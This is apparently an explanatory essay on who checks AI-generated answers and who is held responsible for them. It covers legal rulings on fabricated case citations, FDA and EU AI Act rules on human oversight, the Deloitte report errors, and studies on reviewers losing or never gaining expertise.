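A user can set up a rough version of a debate by asking a second model for the best case against the first one's answer. Unlike asking whether it agrees, this makes the second model look for faults even if it would have given the same answer. It may invent some, so the user should look up whatever it cites. But suppose the first model has recommended clarithromycin and overlooked that the patient takes simvastatin. If the second model is told to find reasons why the prescription might be dangerous, its reply will probably include a question about what else the patient takes, which the patient is well placed to answer.

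## Who is held responsible for checking

The person who can verify an answer may not be the person responsible for it. A law student can find out in two minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but the lawyer who signed the document has to explain the citation to the judge. Professional rules mostly settle in advance who is responsible, and that person stays responsible even if somebody else was better placed to find the error.

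People who demand expert review often don't distinguish between the two ideas. "A doctor must approve it" can mean that only a doctor would notice a mistake, which is premise 3. It can also mean that an injured patient needs someone to hold responsible, which may be a good reason to require a doctor's approval even if premise 3 is false.

### What lawyers must check

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that nearly all US states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, though they need not become AI experts. They may not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgement, and they must review its output before filing anything in court. Managers must set policies and train their staff.

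The ABA's opinion is advisory, and it doesn't require the same amount of checking for every task. A lawyer who has read a small set of contracts and found a tool's summaries of them accurate may not have to read every contract when the tool summarises a larger set. The ABA thus accepts checking only a sample for some work, but not for the citations in a court filing.

In June 2025 the English High Court held, in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Such sources include the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work when they rely on it.

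A tax tribunal had suggested, among other precautions, telling the tool not to answer if it is unsure. The High Court did not think this would materially reduce the risk, which fits the evidence that models are often confident when they are wrong.

Lawyers who put false material before a court risk public criticism, an order to pay costs, referral to their regulator and, if they knew it was false, up to two years in prison for contempt. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, and warned that judges would ask in future cases whether they had.

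### The Ayinde case

Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court because it had not housed him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him and instructed a pupil (trainee) barrister to draft the claim. Five of the cases she cited did not exist. One of them had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law requires councils to house people during such a review, but the statute only says that they "may".

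In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times but never got them. In March it sent the council a reply she had drafted, which called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

Nobody established where the cases came from. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the High Court's view, she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and either would be contempt. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the people who trained and supervised her might also have been at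 fault. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. It cleared the paralegal who had sent the March email because she had followed her supervisor's instructions.

Finding the fake cases took no legal expertise, since anyone can search the National Archives' website for free. A non-lawyer could also partly check the error about the statute by reading the word "may", but it takes a lawyer to judge when a council can lawfully refuse.

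The court heard a second case at the same time, in which Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from two companies in a Qatari banking group. He had done legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Al-Haroun apologised and tried to absolve his solicitor, but the High Court held that the solicitor was responsible for the accuracy of the material and referred him to his regulator. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application, apparently without pointing out the fake citations. The barrister had not put those citations before the court.

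### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

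These figures don't show how often lawyers fail to check. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, some of the cases concern people who represented themselves, and the database can't include undetected fakes. Use of AI also grew quickly over the same period. Still, American judges had been punishing lawyers for fake citations since 2023, so the threat of a penalty hasn't been enough to make everyone look up their citations.

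### The FDA's test for medical software

In medicine, the rules start with the maker of the software. The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians escapes this regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
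3. It supports a clinician's decision and does not replace or direct the clinician's judgement.
4. It enables the clinician to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and so not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends ways to meet the fourth condition. The maker should explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how the developers built it and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should also point out relevant gaps in the patient's data. In the simvastatin example, it could include a note to the doctor that no list of current medicines was available when the software suggested clarithromycin.

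The FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review when a decision is urgent, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition. The law firm Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency previously treated urgency under the third condition and still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

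The rules also depend on who reads the advice. Software that warns clinicians about drug interactions based on current labels can be exempt. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some products. This part of the law reflects something like premise 3, since it is more lenient when a professional stands between the software and the patient.

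The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors never open the explanation. Trials in which physicians followed planted errors suggest that many would miss mistakes anyway. The exemption also doesn't decide who pays if a patient is harmed. Under American malpractice law, that usually depends on whether the doctor took the care a reasonable colleague would have. A doctor who approved clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin would struggle to defend that by pointing to the software, because the label forbids the combination.

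### Human overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the checkers more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or help judges research the law. A chatbot that a solicitor uses for research generally doesn't count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

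Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority is an important addition to the usual demand for expertise, because a recruiter may see that a system has rejected a good applicant but be unable to act if the company expects recruiters to follow the ranking.

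These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the trade association Leaseurope (2026) notes, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

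The same regulation weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The requirement on automation bias is also modest. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, the physicians who got flawed advice did much worse than the others, even though they had been trained to evaluate a model's output. Awareness alone probably won't protect overseers who have 30 seconds for each case.

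### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants don't need a licence to write a policy report, so their responsibility comes mainly from their contract and reputation. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that enforces welfare rules. The department paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) and published the report in July. Newsday (2025) reported that it contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a language model, GPT-4o. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations.

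Neither the firm nor the department noticed the errors. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found them and alerted the media. One reference was to a book on the welfare state supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book and thought Crawford was unlikely to have written it. Correspondence released by the department (DEWR) includes a journalist's enquiry about the book.

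The case gives premise 3 some support. Anyone could have confirmed from a library catalogue that the book didn't exist, but a reader who knew the field had a reason to look. A clerk told to look up every reference would also have found the error, without knowing any welfare law.

Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in a letter on 14 October. The letter's standard footer includes a notice that a professional standards scheme limits the company's liability. Such schemes cap the damages that clients can win in court, so even a firm that accepts responsibility may not pay the full cost of a mistake.

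### Blame without the power to check

Naming a responsible person can hide the real cause of an error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, protecting the system and the company behind it as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

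One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel had misled them.

Expert review of a model's answers can work the same way. Suppose a hospital has a doctor approve 300 model-written replies to patients in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, the doctor has 96 seconds for each. Some replies will omit a dangerous drug interaction, and the doctor won't always have time to open the patient's record and see that the patient takes simvastatin. The doctor's approval then gives the patient someone to sue and the hospital someone to discipline, but it catches few errors.

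Defenders of liability reply that people check more carefully when they are liable for mistakes. Haringey Law Centre had never verified the cases that barristers cited. After the judge's order, its chief executive told all staff to check every citation. The council's solicitor did look for the cases, and he also had a reason to check, since his client stood to lose.

Both sides can be right, because they have different situations in mind. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, the lawyer is responsible for a fake citation, because the lawyer can look it up in minutes. When a hurried doctor misses a drug interaction, the hospital is more likely to be responsible, because it could have connected the model to the patient's list of medicines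 or given the doctor fewer replies to approve. Holding only the doctor liable would mostly make the doctor anxious and do little to prevent the error.

Existing rules partly address this. In its treatment of urgent decisions, the FDA recognises that a reviewer without time can't really review, and the AI Act will require that reviewers have authority and support as well as competence. In the Ayinde case, the High Court refused to let the most junior people take all the blame. But courts usually get involved after the harm, and the easiest person to find is whoever signed the document.

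### Whether there will be enough competent checkers

Rules that require a competent reviewer can work only if there are enough such reviewers, and Catalini and colleagues doubt there will be. One worry is that experts who rely on AI will lose their skills, and a separate worry is that beginners won't acquire them.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI, which is not a language model, marks possible growths on the video. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

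| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter to patients. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less attentive when it is off. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, which suggests a change of habit that practice without the AI might reverse.

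Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the other group, and the gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a checker most needs. The assistant's users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

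Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or repair most of their code generally scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, generally scored 65% or more. These groups were small. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to learn. The experiment covered only about an hour's work, so it can't show whether a programmer who delegates for years would stay at the early Dreyfus stages.

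Beginners also need jobs where they can learn. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

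Interest rates rose over the same period, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers tried to account for both by comparing workers within the same firm, but this can't rule out every other cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records up to 2024. The evidence for a fall in junior hiring is therefore strongest for a few occupations in one country. Medicine may be better protected, because governments and professional bodies largely decide how many doctors to train.

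### Training experts with AI

AI can also help to train the people who will check it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents. With an AI assistant suggesting replies, the agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the less skilled and less experienced gained the most. Agents apparently learnt from the suggestions, because when the software went down, those who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, and those with more exposure to it kept more of the gain.

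The design of the tool affects how well students do without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints based on guidance from teachers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

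None of these studies trained people to review a model's answers. Airport security offers a method. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A hospital could similarly slip known errors, such as clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin, into the drafts that junior doctors review, and remove them before they reached a patient. The doctors would get prompt feedback, which they rarely get from real cases, and errors would no longer be so rare that reviewers stop looking for them. The hospital would also learn what share of the errors its reviewers catch, and could use that to decide how much to rely on their approval.
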